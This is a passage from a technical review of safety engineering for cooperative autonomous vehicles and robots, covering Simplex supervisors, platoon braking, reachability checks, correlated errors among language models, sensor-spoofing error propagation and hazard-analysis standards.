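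*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, adds a bounded bias, such as a constant sensor offset. Noise and bias do not appear in its stability condition and affect only how large the remaining error can be, so a controller can pass the stability test and still steadily keep the wrong distance. A partner whose position estimate is off would cause this kind of error.

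### A simple supervisor for a complex driver

Run-time assurance uses a simpler, verified component to check a complex one during operation and override it if necessary, without trying to predict how perception will err. The classic design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A complex controller drives the car while a simple one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the car leaves the set of states from which that controller can still keep it safe.

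Perception Simplex applies this idea to obstacle detection. A simple lidar detector runs alongside the neural network and is certain to find any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers use this guarantee to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle that the simple detector finds, the car brakes to a full stop. But the safety layer has no lane information, so the car also stops for harmless obstacles beside its path.

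*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these unnecessary stops with links in both directions. Through the first, the safety layer sends the planner the constraint that its plan violates, and the planner tries again. If the new plan passes the verified check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car takes the verified safe action. Every action is therefore safe as long as the check is correct and the car starts in a state from which a safe action exists.

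The second link gives the safety layer the lane boundaries found by the neural network. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores those further away. Safety standards normally forbid using unverified information this way. Bansal and colleagues prove that if lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's output, the original guarantee still holds, though it covers only faults in obstacle detection. They prohibit the safety layer from using anything that feeds the network's obstacle detector, because a single fault in that shared input could disable both detectors.

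The link does add risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a failure directly, *f*₂ the same for an obstacle-detection fault, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The overall probability of failure is then

$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

With values of 20%, 50% and 30%, this comes to 32%, compared with 20% for Perception Simplex and 60% with no safety layer. How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors work, but their definition of independence allows both functions to use the same camera images, so a common-cause failure is possible.

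In CARLA, they made the neural network miss a parked obstacle and ran each system ten times per scenario:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With the lane link added | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

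The improvement from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. The driving network in CARLA could not accept constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested the first link separately in another simulator, nuPlan. There the car got past the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both links in one system. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

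### When a safe stop endangers others

A full stop protects a car from what is ahead but can endanger the cars behind. Bansal and colleagues recorded no collisions in their CARLA tests, but the tests had no other traffic and so did not measure this risk. The stop may also be unnecessary, for example when shared perception reports an obstacle that does not exist.

Two cars are travelling at 25 metres a second, 23.75 metres apart (a time gap of 0.75 seconds plus a standstill distance of 5 metres). The first brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in about 39 metres. The second starts braking half a second later and, on worn tyres, manages only 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 65 metres to stop, nearly 2 metres more than it has, and hits the stationary car at about 17 kilometres an hour. The line of cars may well have been string stable, because string stability analysis assumes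 that every car can brake as hard as its controller commands.

Designers therefore have to define a safe fallback for the group. Either the leader's hardest automatic braking must be gentle enough for the weakest brakes and the shortest gap behind it, or the gaps must be long enough for the hardest stop any car might make.

*Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) proves by induction, one car at a time, that every gap stays above a fixed minimum if the leader never reverses and each follower's spacing error settles without influence from other errors. The induction works because a follower that never reverses gives the next car the same starting condition. The proof assumes exact information about the car ahead. Without that, it needs further assumptions, including a stricter form of string stability and a standstill distance large enough to absorb the errors.

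Keeping platoons short limits how much a disturbance can grow, because it passes through fewer cars. At a gain of 1.1 per car, it grows by a factor of 1.6 over five cars and 2.6 over ten. Böhm and colleagues' method can widen the gaps before anyone needs to brake, and Synergistic Simplex makes full stops rarer. These measures reduce the danger to following cars but do not guarantee that a sudden stop is safe for them.

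### Checking a command against everything it could lead to

Another approach is to check each agent's next movement against those of the others before it starts. Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could reach within a set time, given limits on its commands and disturbances. Suppose a robot knows its position to within 5 centimetres and moves at 0.5 metres a second, give or take 0.1. After 1.5 seconds it will be between 0.55 and 0.95 metres ahead of its estimated starting point. If that whole range is free of obstacles, the robot will not hit anything at that moment, provided the limits are right.

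*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) uses this to coordinate two robots, a four-legged one with a camera and a small car without one. A central server receives the camera images. One model describes the scene, and a language model proposes an action such as proceeding, replanning or stopping. Neither model can move a robot on its own, because a separate program must first check each command.

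For each robot, the program calculates a reachable set *R* in 15 steps of a tenth of a second:

$$R_{k+1} = A_k R_k \oplus B_k U_k \oplus G_k W_k \oplus L_k$$

*U* contains the possible commands, *W* the disturbances and *L* the errors from simplifying the robot's motion. The symbol ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The program represents the sets as zonotopes, symmetric shapes that a computer can add and transform quickly. It approves a command only if the region the robot could pass through avoids all obstacles (with a safety buffer), stays within a corridor known to be passable, and does not overlap the other robot's region.

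The third test partly addresses the objection about sudden stops. Each robot's region includes its starting position, so if one robot stays where it is, the other's approved path already avoids it. But the test requires a lot of space: for cars following each other at 25 metres a second, it would reject any gap shorter than about 37 metres, twice the distance that CACC needs in Ma and colleagues' example.

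The server orders a hold or stop if the camera and robot data do not match in time. It withholds a command if the scene description is malformed or processing has taken too long, and robots discard old commands. In the tests with a moving person, a command stayed valid for 2 seconds, long enough for someone walking normally to cover nearly 3 metres. The obstacle buffer has a term for the robot's movement during the delay but no separate term for the person's.

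Over 65 seconds of operation, the program approved motion in 39.8% of 1,953 decision cycles:

| Situation | Motion approved |
|---|---|
| Office with a clear path | 56.4% |
| Top of a staircase | 0% |
| Corridor with a pedestrian | 47.7% |
| Tracking a person at close range | 37.9% |

The staircase example shows why the corridor test is useful. An obstacle check alone would have let the robot drive towards the stairs, because there was nothing to hit.

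The numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The cycles run 30 times a second, but Dwedar and colleagues budget about 1.2 seconds for a complete decision, so only about 54 decisions would fit into 65 seconds one after another. That budget is a design estimate, not a measurement. They also left planned comparisons with the reachability check switched off for future work, so nobody knows how many of the withheld commands would have caused harm. During close-range tracking, the program approved motion in at least 6% of cycles in which the system's own safety state was "unsafe". Dwedar and colleagues intend to allow some movement near an obstacle if a verified corridor remains, but the label and the approval measure different things.

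Holding still is also much easier for these robots than for cars, because they averaged only 9 centimetres a second. A server failure would cut off new commands to both robots at once, and checking each robot separately does not protect against that. Their onboard controllers are still responsible for emergency braking.

Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, propose moving some of these safeguards from software into hardware. Programmable chips would reject late or unauthorised messages, and circuits next to the motors would limit thrust even if communication failed. They have not yet built a prototype, and they leave open how to change the rules safely when agents join or leave during a mission.

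## How one fault passes through several layers

Suppose each of an agent's four layers works correctly in 99% of cases. If the layers fail independently and any one failure spoils the outcome, the agent is right in about 96% of cases (0.99⁴). If five such agents must all be right, all twenty layers must work, which happens in about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰). For the group to be right in 99% of cases, each layer could fail only about once in 2,000 cases instead of once in 100.

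This calculation is a useful warning against judging a group by its parts' test scores, but real systems can fail more or less often than it predicts. It assumes that every error causes the system to fail. In practice, a tracker can ignore an object that appears in one camera frame and vanishes in the next, and a half-metre error in the position of a car two streets away rarely affects a planner's decisions. If later layers prevent 80% of perception errors from causing a failure, perception adds only 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate instead of 1.

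The calculation can also be too optimistic because it counts each output as either right or wrong. Under Guo and colleagues' scoring, a detection can count as correct even if its box is well out of place. Suppose a tenth of the "correct" boxes are noticeably off, and the prediction software fails on a fifth of those. That adds two percentage points of failures, which neither part's own test would show if engineers tested the prediction software on exact positions.

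### Chains and back-ups

Whether the layers fail independently makes little difference to the reliability of a single stack. If four layers are each right 99% of the time and all fail in the same cases, such as in thick fog, the stack is right 99% of the time. If they never fail in the same case, it is right 96% of the time, which is almost the same as for independent failures. Assuming independence therefore gives nearly the worst result when every part must work, but it can be far too optimistic when parts back each other up.

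Take two agents that watch the same crossing and each miss 1% of objects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object in 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's misses have a cause that affects both, such as fog or a flaw in a detector that both use. With *p* for the miss rate and *c* for the shared portion, the chance that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = c\,p + \big((1-c)\,p\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

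That is 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent misses, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. Adding a third agent with the same weakness would lower the figure only to 0.10%. Halving the shared portion instead would lower it to 0.06%, so removing a common weakness helps more here than adding another observer.

Safety engineers call this the beta-factor model and use it widely in the nuclear, railway and process industries. Shared faults also make voting less reliable. In Patel and colleagues' example of five agents with a 5% error rate, if a tenth of the mistakes hit all five at once, the vote would be wrong in about 0.6% of cases instead of 0.1%.

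Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the field has no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure after almost five decades of analysis. One definition from the nuclear industry requires the faults to exist simultaneously or within a short interval, while NASA's covers any failures with a shared cause during the same mission. If a bad software update makes one car miss a pedestrian in the morning and another car miss one in the afternoon, the first definition would probably exclude the pair, even though the update caused both failures.

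A cascade can leave the same record as a shared cause such as fog, with two agents wrong about the same object. The remedies differ because cutting the link between the agents stops one from misleading the other, but doesn't stop fog from impairing the perception of both.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Some of the best measurements of shared errors come from language models, because researchers can put the same question to dozens of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the link between individual and joint errors. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation *r*, then

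$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, they are both wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when the weaker model also makes every mistake the better one makes. The correlation between the errors of the two agents at the crossing was about 0.1. For language models, it is often several times higher.

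In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Part of the excess surely comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when different companies had built them. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes and still be poor at catching each other's.

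*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. With *k* models and an average correlation *r* between pairs, that number is

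$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models at the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

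The test's "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these shared errors are debatable. But the same measure gave 5.8 votes for human annotators, so ambiguity alone does not explain the models' result.

Correlations between pairs can still understate the risk that a large group fails together. If three agents are each wrong half the time and no two agents' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together in anywhere from none to a quarter of cases without changing the pairwise figures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports such a gap among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, so no vote among their answers could be right on those problems. The pairwise correlations had predicted a rate of 2.3%.

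The 5.2% comes from 17 problems out of 330, so the true figure could plausibly be from 3 to 8%. Errors in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, and a few of them would change the result noticeably. Newer models will no doubt solve some of the 17. Whatever the exact figure, how often pairs of models fail together does not mathematically determine how often the whole group does.

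### Does mixing models help?

Using models from different makers is one remedy, but it made little difference in one test. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 openly available models from five families, using simple classifiers called probes that read a model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family (8.9% against 8.4%). The gain is so small because individual error rates contribute about as much to the joint rate in the formula as correlation does, and a more diverse partner may be less accurate.

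Some evidence favours mixing different models. In a test based on the card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compared copies of one Claude model with a group of four different Claude models. The mixed models were less accurate individually, but they were less likely to jointly misread a teammate who had received a hint (7.5% of cases, against 9.0% for the copies). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave together, because a count of providers or model families may overstate their diversity.

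Measuring how often two models share an error normally requires known answers, which a working system lacks. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by putting a claim and its opposite to two models separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The rate at which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared errors.

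The minimum can be far too low because when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look just like agreement on the truth. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30 and 78% of shared errors in written answers, but as few as 5% for some probes, which had learned to treat opposite claims consistently. So the check works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which a developer would usually prefer.

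In these comparisons, the models answered without seeing each other's answers. Agents that exchange messages can also pass errors to each other, as in the spread model, so such tests may understate how often agents working together are wrong at the same time.

### A graph of error paths

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) propose the System Error Propagation Graph as a way to work out which errors get through a stack, which multiplying probabilities does not show. Their paper *SoK*, first posted in September 2025, surveys 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones.

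The graph has three types of node: a sensor disturbance, an error inside the vehicle, and a physical consequence such as hard braking or a collision. These correspond roughly to the fault, error and failure of ordinary safety analysis. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold before the error can pass along it. An arrow can start from several nodes, so it can represent a failure that requires two errors at once, such as a camera and a lidar both missing the same car.

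Each node also has a few attributes. They record how precise the error is, how consistently it appears from one frame to the next, how large it is compared with ordinary faults, whether it changes over time, and how close to the vehicle it takes effect. There is one for whether the vehicle itself is moving. By default an error keeps its attributes as it passes from one part of the stack to the next, and rules describe the exceptions:

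| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | The error continues only if the faulty sensor dominates the combined result |
| Tracking | An error that appears in many but not all frames can become continuous |
| Prediction | A continuous, changing error at medium distance can become a conflict close to the vehicle |
| Planning | Some errors affect the plan only in certain scenes |
| Braking or collision | The error must be close and the vehicle must be moving |

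Tracking makes errors persist because it is designed to bridge gaps in detection. When the detector misses a real car for a frame, the tracker keeps the car in its list of objects, and it likewise keeps a false car after the detector stops reporting it. Prediction then extends the error into the future. Suppose a car's estimated position drifts sideways by 30 centimetres over half a second. The tracker infers a sideways speed of 0.6 metres a second, and a predictor that continues this motion will place the car another 1.2 metres to the side two seconds later.

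### Following a ghost vehicle

The survey's worked example is a ghost vehicle in the lidar data. If the ghost appears directly ahead, the error follows a short path in which the lidar detector reports an obstacle, sensor fusion accepts it, and the planner brakes hard. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this path possible but often impractical for an attacker, because faking a convincing object at close range requires a dense set of laser points.

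A ghost object at medium distance gives the planner no immediate reason to brake. But if it appears in enough frames and seems to move, the tracker assigns it a path and the predictor extends that path into the car's own. The planner then brakes hard to avoid a predicted collision with an object that isn't there.

The error can also die out at several points along the same path. A camera that clearly shows an empty road may outweigh the lidar, and a ghost object that appears only intermittently may never become a track. Baidu's driving software Apollo smooths each object's path before prediction and may skip prediction for an object that barely moves. A small position error on a parked car would then go no further, although it might cause trouble in a simpler research system. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey had been evaluated against fused sensors,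 so there is little evidence on how often fusion suppresses errors.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues also ran three demonstrations on real driving data:

- A nearby car whose label flipped to "motorcycle" for half a second lost its track, and because the new track was too short, the software predicted no path for the car at all.
- A one-second delay in the lidar data made the fused detector miss a vehicle ten metres ahead.
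- An error of less than a metre in the ego vehicle's own position led to a prediction that another car would accelerate towards it.

As the last case shows, a vehicle uses its own position nearly everywhere, so one localisation error can enter several parts of the stack at once. All three cases are single examples and can't be used to estimate how common such chains are.

Experts build each graph by hand, with two of them working separately from the same rules and then settling their differences. Fifteen specialists in vehicle security each reviewed one graph, and at least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on each of six points. Only 53% found its representation of uncertainty adequate. The graph is qualitative, so it can show that a path exists but not how often errors follow it.

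The graph excludes attacks through the network between connected vehicles, which is a more serious limitation for multi-agent systems. A ghost object that arrives in another car's message would presumably pass through the same tracker and predictor, but the published rules do not cover how it reaches them. The graph also leaves out driving software in which one model does everything, because such software has no separate parts to draw.

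### When half a metre becomes several

A later study with the same lead author, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026), measured a fault path that does begin in shared data. One participant in cooperative perception shifted the apparent position of a real vehicle near the ego vehicle by at most 0.5 metres per frame. The false data passed through intermediate fusion, then a standard tracker, then a predictor with a two-second horizon.

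The error grew at each stage. Shifts of half a metre per frame led to a tracking error of about 1.4 metres and typically put the predicted path off by 3 to 5 metres. Interference raised the average deviation from 0.7 to nearly 10 metres in the strongest tests on simulated recordings, and from 3.1 to 5.7 metres on real recordings.

The 10-metre average overstates the danger. The median in those tests was only about 3 metres, so a minority of very large deviations pulls the average up. Many of the false paths also led away from the ego vehicle. On average, the closest predicted distance between the two vehicles shrank by only 0.2 to 0.5 metres, from about 4.6 metres. In 25 to 46% of these simulated cases and 11% of the real ones, that distance was below 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software.

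Zhang, Zhang and Mao also tested the full stack in closed loop in CARLA. In the "move-in" tests, a vehicle in the next lane appeared to enter the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs (75%) and on average lost about half its speed within a second. In the opposite tests, a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appeared to be out of the way, and the ego vehicle braked late in 4 of 10 runs.

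With 12 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 95%. The cars were travelling at only about 22 kilometres an hour, and on some roads the braking did not recur when the researchers repeated the run. The tests do show that a position error in one agent's message can make another agent brake, even when the error is too small to look suspicious.

The failed attempts are just as informative, because they show where a stack filters errors:

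- In one case, the tracker's smoothing absorbed the shift almost entirely.
- In another, the vehicle was crossing at a right angle, so the predictor extended its path away from the ego vehicle regardless of the shift.
- Once, the false cut-in got through tracking and prediction, but it was far enough ahead that the planner did not react.
- A vehicle that had seemed to leave the lane reappeared there in later frames, and the ego vehicle stopped safely.

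### Why most checks missed the shift

Earlier defences detected less than 13% of the shifts in these driving scenarios. The researchers had set each defence to raise a false alarm on 5% of normal data, and even random flagging at that rate would have caught 5% of the shifts.

Some of these defences measure how unusual a sender's data is across the whole scene, so a half-metre shift of one car hardly changes the result. Others compare the agents' maps of free and occupied ground, but the shifted car still covers most of the ground the real car occupies. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore propose a local check that examines only the data around objects that could affect the ego vehicle's next move. It caught 58 to 84% of the shifts in simulated recordings and 49 to 53% in real ones.

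A false-alarm rate of 5% is too high for a check that can make a car brake, because at ten checks a second it would mean about one false alarm every two seconds for each object. The local check also responds partly to traces that deliberate manipulation leaves in the shared data. A car with a misaligned sensor could report the same wrong position without those traces, so the detection rates probably do not apply to accidental errors.

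### Passing on doubt along with the answer

Each layer can also help limit cascades by passing on the uncertainty in its output. A detector might report that an object is a cyclist with 70% probability and a pedestrian with 30%, instead of just "cyclist". The predictor can then allow for both kinds of movement, and the planner can leave more room.

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compared two predictors with nearly the same design. Trajectron++ uses only an object's movements, while HAICU also takes in the probabilities of its possible types. Both passed their predictions to the same planner. For each moment, the planner works out an area that should contain the other vehicle's centre *y* with a chosen probability *p*:

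$$(y-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(y-\mu) \le \chi^2_{2,p}$$

Here μ is the predicted position, Σ is its uncertainty in each direction, and the value on the right comes from a standard statistical table. The planner enlarges this area by the size of both vehicles and plans a path that avoids it. At a probability of 95% and a standard deviation of half a metre in every direction, the area has a radius of 1.2 metres before the enlargement. If the standard deviation doubles, so does the radius, so a less certain prediction makes the vehicle keep a greater distance.

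In closed-loop tests on nuPlan, which is based on recorded traffic, the overall scores out of 1 were:

| Prediction method | Looking 3 seconds ahead | Looking 8 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.70 | 0.72 |

HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is well outside the margin of error at 8 seconds but not at 3 seconds. It also did not clearly beat a crude baseline that assumes every vehicle continues at its current speed.

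The planner drove better with HAICU's predictions than with Trajectron++'s at 8 seconds, although HAICU's predicted positions were less accurate, with an average error of 5.7 metres against 4.7. Shah and colleagues conclude that a realistic spread of possible positions matters more to such a planner than a good single guess. HAICU did assign higher probability to what happened, but on a direct measure of calibration, or how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, the two predictors were equal at 8 seconds and HAICU was slightly worse at 3. The evidence that calibration in this strict sense matters to the planner is therefore weaker than their conclusion implies.

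A bigger limitation is that the study did not test whether it helps for a car's perception layer to report its uncertainty while driving. The nuPlan data used in the driving tests contains no probabilities for object types, so HAICU had none to pass on. It had been trained with such probabilities earlier, on another dataset, so the study does support training a predictor on uncertain data.

Stating more uncertainty can also make driving worse. When Shah and colleagues multiplied HAICU's uncertainty by five, the driving score fell from 0.73 to 0.64. Dividing it by three gave 0.77, which is close enough to 0.73 that the difference could be chance. A planner that leaves too much room makes less progress, and the extra caution did not increase the time to collision.

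The receiver also has to use the information. The planner in this study must keep its distance, whereas language-model agents in Gong and colleagues' tests read a warning that a draft was unverified and followed the draft anyway. Xing and Lin suggest making the response compulsory through checkpoints between layers. If a model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the system would call in a person or switch to a fallback instead of passing the output on. They offer this as a research direction and have no measurements of it.

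A checkpoint of this kind would stop only errors that come with low confidence. In Zhang, Zhang and Mao's single-frame tests, when the false data shifted detections, their average confidence fell by only 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold strict enough to reject those detections would reject many good ones too.

Shared causes can also lead an agent to underestimate its error when it combines uncertain reports. Suppose two cars each report a pedestrian's position with a standard deviation of one metre, and the ego vehicle averages the reports. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres, and the planner can safely pass a little closer. If both errors come from the same faulty map, the standard deviation is still one metre, and a planner that assumes independence will reduce its safety margin even though the second report added no information.

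## Finding hazards and threats before deployment

Guo and colleagues could count errors in cooperative perception because they had working systems to run. Hazard analysis starts earlier, from a description of what a system should do, while the design is still easy to change. Threat modelling does the same for deliberate harm. Both depend on people anticipating what could go wrong, which gets harder when the danger lies in what one agent tells another.

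### Rating the functions of one vehicle

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, which deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its hazard analysis begins with an "item", a system or set of systems that carries out a function of the vehicle, such as steering or the parking brake. Analysts list the ways in which the function could go wrong and combine each one with a driving situation. They then rate each combination, called a hazardous event, on three scales:

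| Rating | What it estimates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) |
| Exposure | How often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous | E0 (practically never) to E4 (high probability) |
| Controllability | Whether the driver, passengers or people nearby could still avoid harm | C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (hard or impossible to control) |

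The ratings determine one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. The standard lists the combinations in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result: 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. With a lower total, or a zero on any scale, ordinary quality management is enough. None of the scales measures how often the malfunction itself happens. The level determines how thoroughly developers have to guard against it.

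Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat point out in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems* that an item belongs to a single vehicle. The standard does not explain how to develop a system of systems, whose parts are built, owned or run separately. Analysts may therefore dismiss a fault because it is harmless to the machine that has it, even though that machine passes wrong data to another and causes an accident there. For example, if the car with the dirty camera has already passed the crossing, its error about the pedestrian endangers only people who depend on the ego vehicle's braking.

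5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) applies the definition more broadly. The industry association reasons that drivers and pedestrians experience any function through what a vehicle does, so an item can also include the mobile network, roadside sensors and parts of other vehicles. This makes the ratings usable for cooperative functions, but it does not settle who is responsible for an item whose parts come from several manufacturers.

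### A shortened analysis for valet parking

A full analysis needs a team of experts to go through every foreseeable malfunction in every relevant situation. For a first, rough estimate, 5GAA proposes a quicker method that reuses finished analyses of similar functions. Its example is automated valet parking, where the driver gets out and a garage's computers guide the empty car to a space at up to 10 kilometres an hour. 5GAA had already analysed tele-operated driving, in which a remote operator drives the car. It expects the two functions to go wrong in similar ways because in both the car has to follow a path it receives from outside.

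To find the hazard, the analysts negate that shared requirement with a guideword, a prompt borrowed from an older method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study). The guideword "wrong" gives "the vehicle follows the wrong trajectory". They then picture this happening in a garage where people are walking:

- Severity is S2, because a car that hits a pedestrian at low speed can cause life-threatening injuries that the person will probably survive.
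- Exposure is E4, because the situation occurs on every drive.
- Controllability is C2, because between 90 and 99% of pedestrians could avoid harm.

The total is 8, so the function gets level B. The corresponding event in tele-operated driving had come out between B and D.

Parts of this estimate are not well supported. 5GAA reused an event from tele-operated driving in which a car becomes an obstacle to other vehicles, but the severity and controllability ratings concern pedestrians. 5GAA gives no data on how many pedestrians could get out of the way. If fewer than 90% could, the controllability rating would be C3 and the level would be C. Reusing an old analysis also misses any hazard that only the new function has.

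The integrity level does not depend on how engineers build the function, so 5GAA leaves the architecture out of this step. The rating therefore does not show which layer's fault could send the car the wrong way. 5GAA lists the main possible causes separately: clocks that disagree, a wrong position, a car that misreports its own speed or steering, a wrong permission to drive, and an emergency stop signal that never arrives.

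### Who has to trust whom

More parties take part in what 5GAA calls Group Start, in which automated vehicles set off together at a traffic light. Each vehicle first declares its path and capabilities, such as how hard it can brake. A traffic control centre sorts the vehicles into groups and chooses a leader for each. The leader checks the information from the centre and the traffic light, tells the others to start, and exchanges updates with them if, say, a pedestrian crosses.

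5GAA's table marks the parties whose part in each task has to be trustworthy:

| What has to be right | Control centre | Traffic light | Lead vehicle | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared vehicle capabilities | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Timing | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Position | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Forming the groups | ✓ | | | |
| Coordination between the vehicles | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Coordination among all parties | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

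The harm a wrong message can do depends on the design. Vehicles that simply follow the lead vehicle repeat its errors, while vehicles that also check with their own cameras can reject a bad instruction. 5GAA assumes the first design, as the worst case.

The row on capabilities matters because a vehicle that overstates its braking ability can end up in a group it does not fit. At best, the group abandons the start; at worst, another vehicle brakes hard and the mismatched one cannot respond in time, as with the car with worn tyres that runs into a leader making a safe stop.

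Trust, as 5GAA defines it, requires a receiver to know the data's intended use, quality and accuracy, and how the sender's system was designed, maintained and operated. A valid signature does not establish this kind of trust.

### Harm without a malfunction

A car can work exactly as its makers intended and still be dangerous because its design cannot cope with the situation. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which ISO 26262 does not. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which 5GAA describes as avoiding unreasonable risks from functional insufficiencies. The pedestrian behind the van falls under this standard. Developers who follow it look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or a blocked view. They try to reduce known dangerous scenarios and discover unknown ones.

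Sharing data can turn a harmless limitation into a dangerous one. In an example from 5GAA, a car's adaptive cruise control sensor measures objects ahead well but has blind spots that do not matter for cruise control. A second car then uses the same data to keep its lane, where those blind spots can be dangerous.

The sender could describe its sensor and its operational design domain, the conditions in which a function is meant to work safely. 5GAA doubts that a sender could transmit all of this. A complete description might be far larger than the sensor data, and it could reveal trade secrets, help someone identify the vehicle, or make the sender liable for its accuracy.

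5GAA suggests defining standard classes of sensor, so that a car only has to name its class. Alternatively, a car could send data only while it is inside its domain, and tell receivers when it is outside. Both ideas require manufacturers to agree on definitions, and the second works best when sender and receiver have similar domains. For example, a car built for motorways could be well within its domain but send data that doesn't meet the needs of a receiver on a side street.

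### STPA in four steps

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, analysts look for control commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. In *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016) used STPA on a module that handles both a vehicle's driving and its messages to other vehicles. Their university, KTH in Stockholm, was building the module into an experimental electric car and a truck for a competition with tasks such as merging two convoys.

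In the first step, analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The KTH team listed three kinds of accident: hitting another vehicle, hitting something else, and accelerating or braking too hard for the driver. They derived seven hazards from these accidents, including too little distance to the vehicle in front.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback between parts of the system. In this module, a supervisory controller activates specialised controllers, such as one for cooperative adaptive cruise control, and these send target values to the vehicle. The team identified nine control loops. Drawing them exposed flaws that led the team to change the architecture several times.

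In the third step, the analysts go through each command and ask whether it could cause a hazard in any of four ways:

- The controller does not give the command.
- The controller gives the command when it should not.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Lost and delayed messages, two of the disturbances in *SafeCoop*, are among the things that can bring about the first and third.

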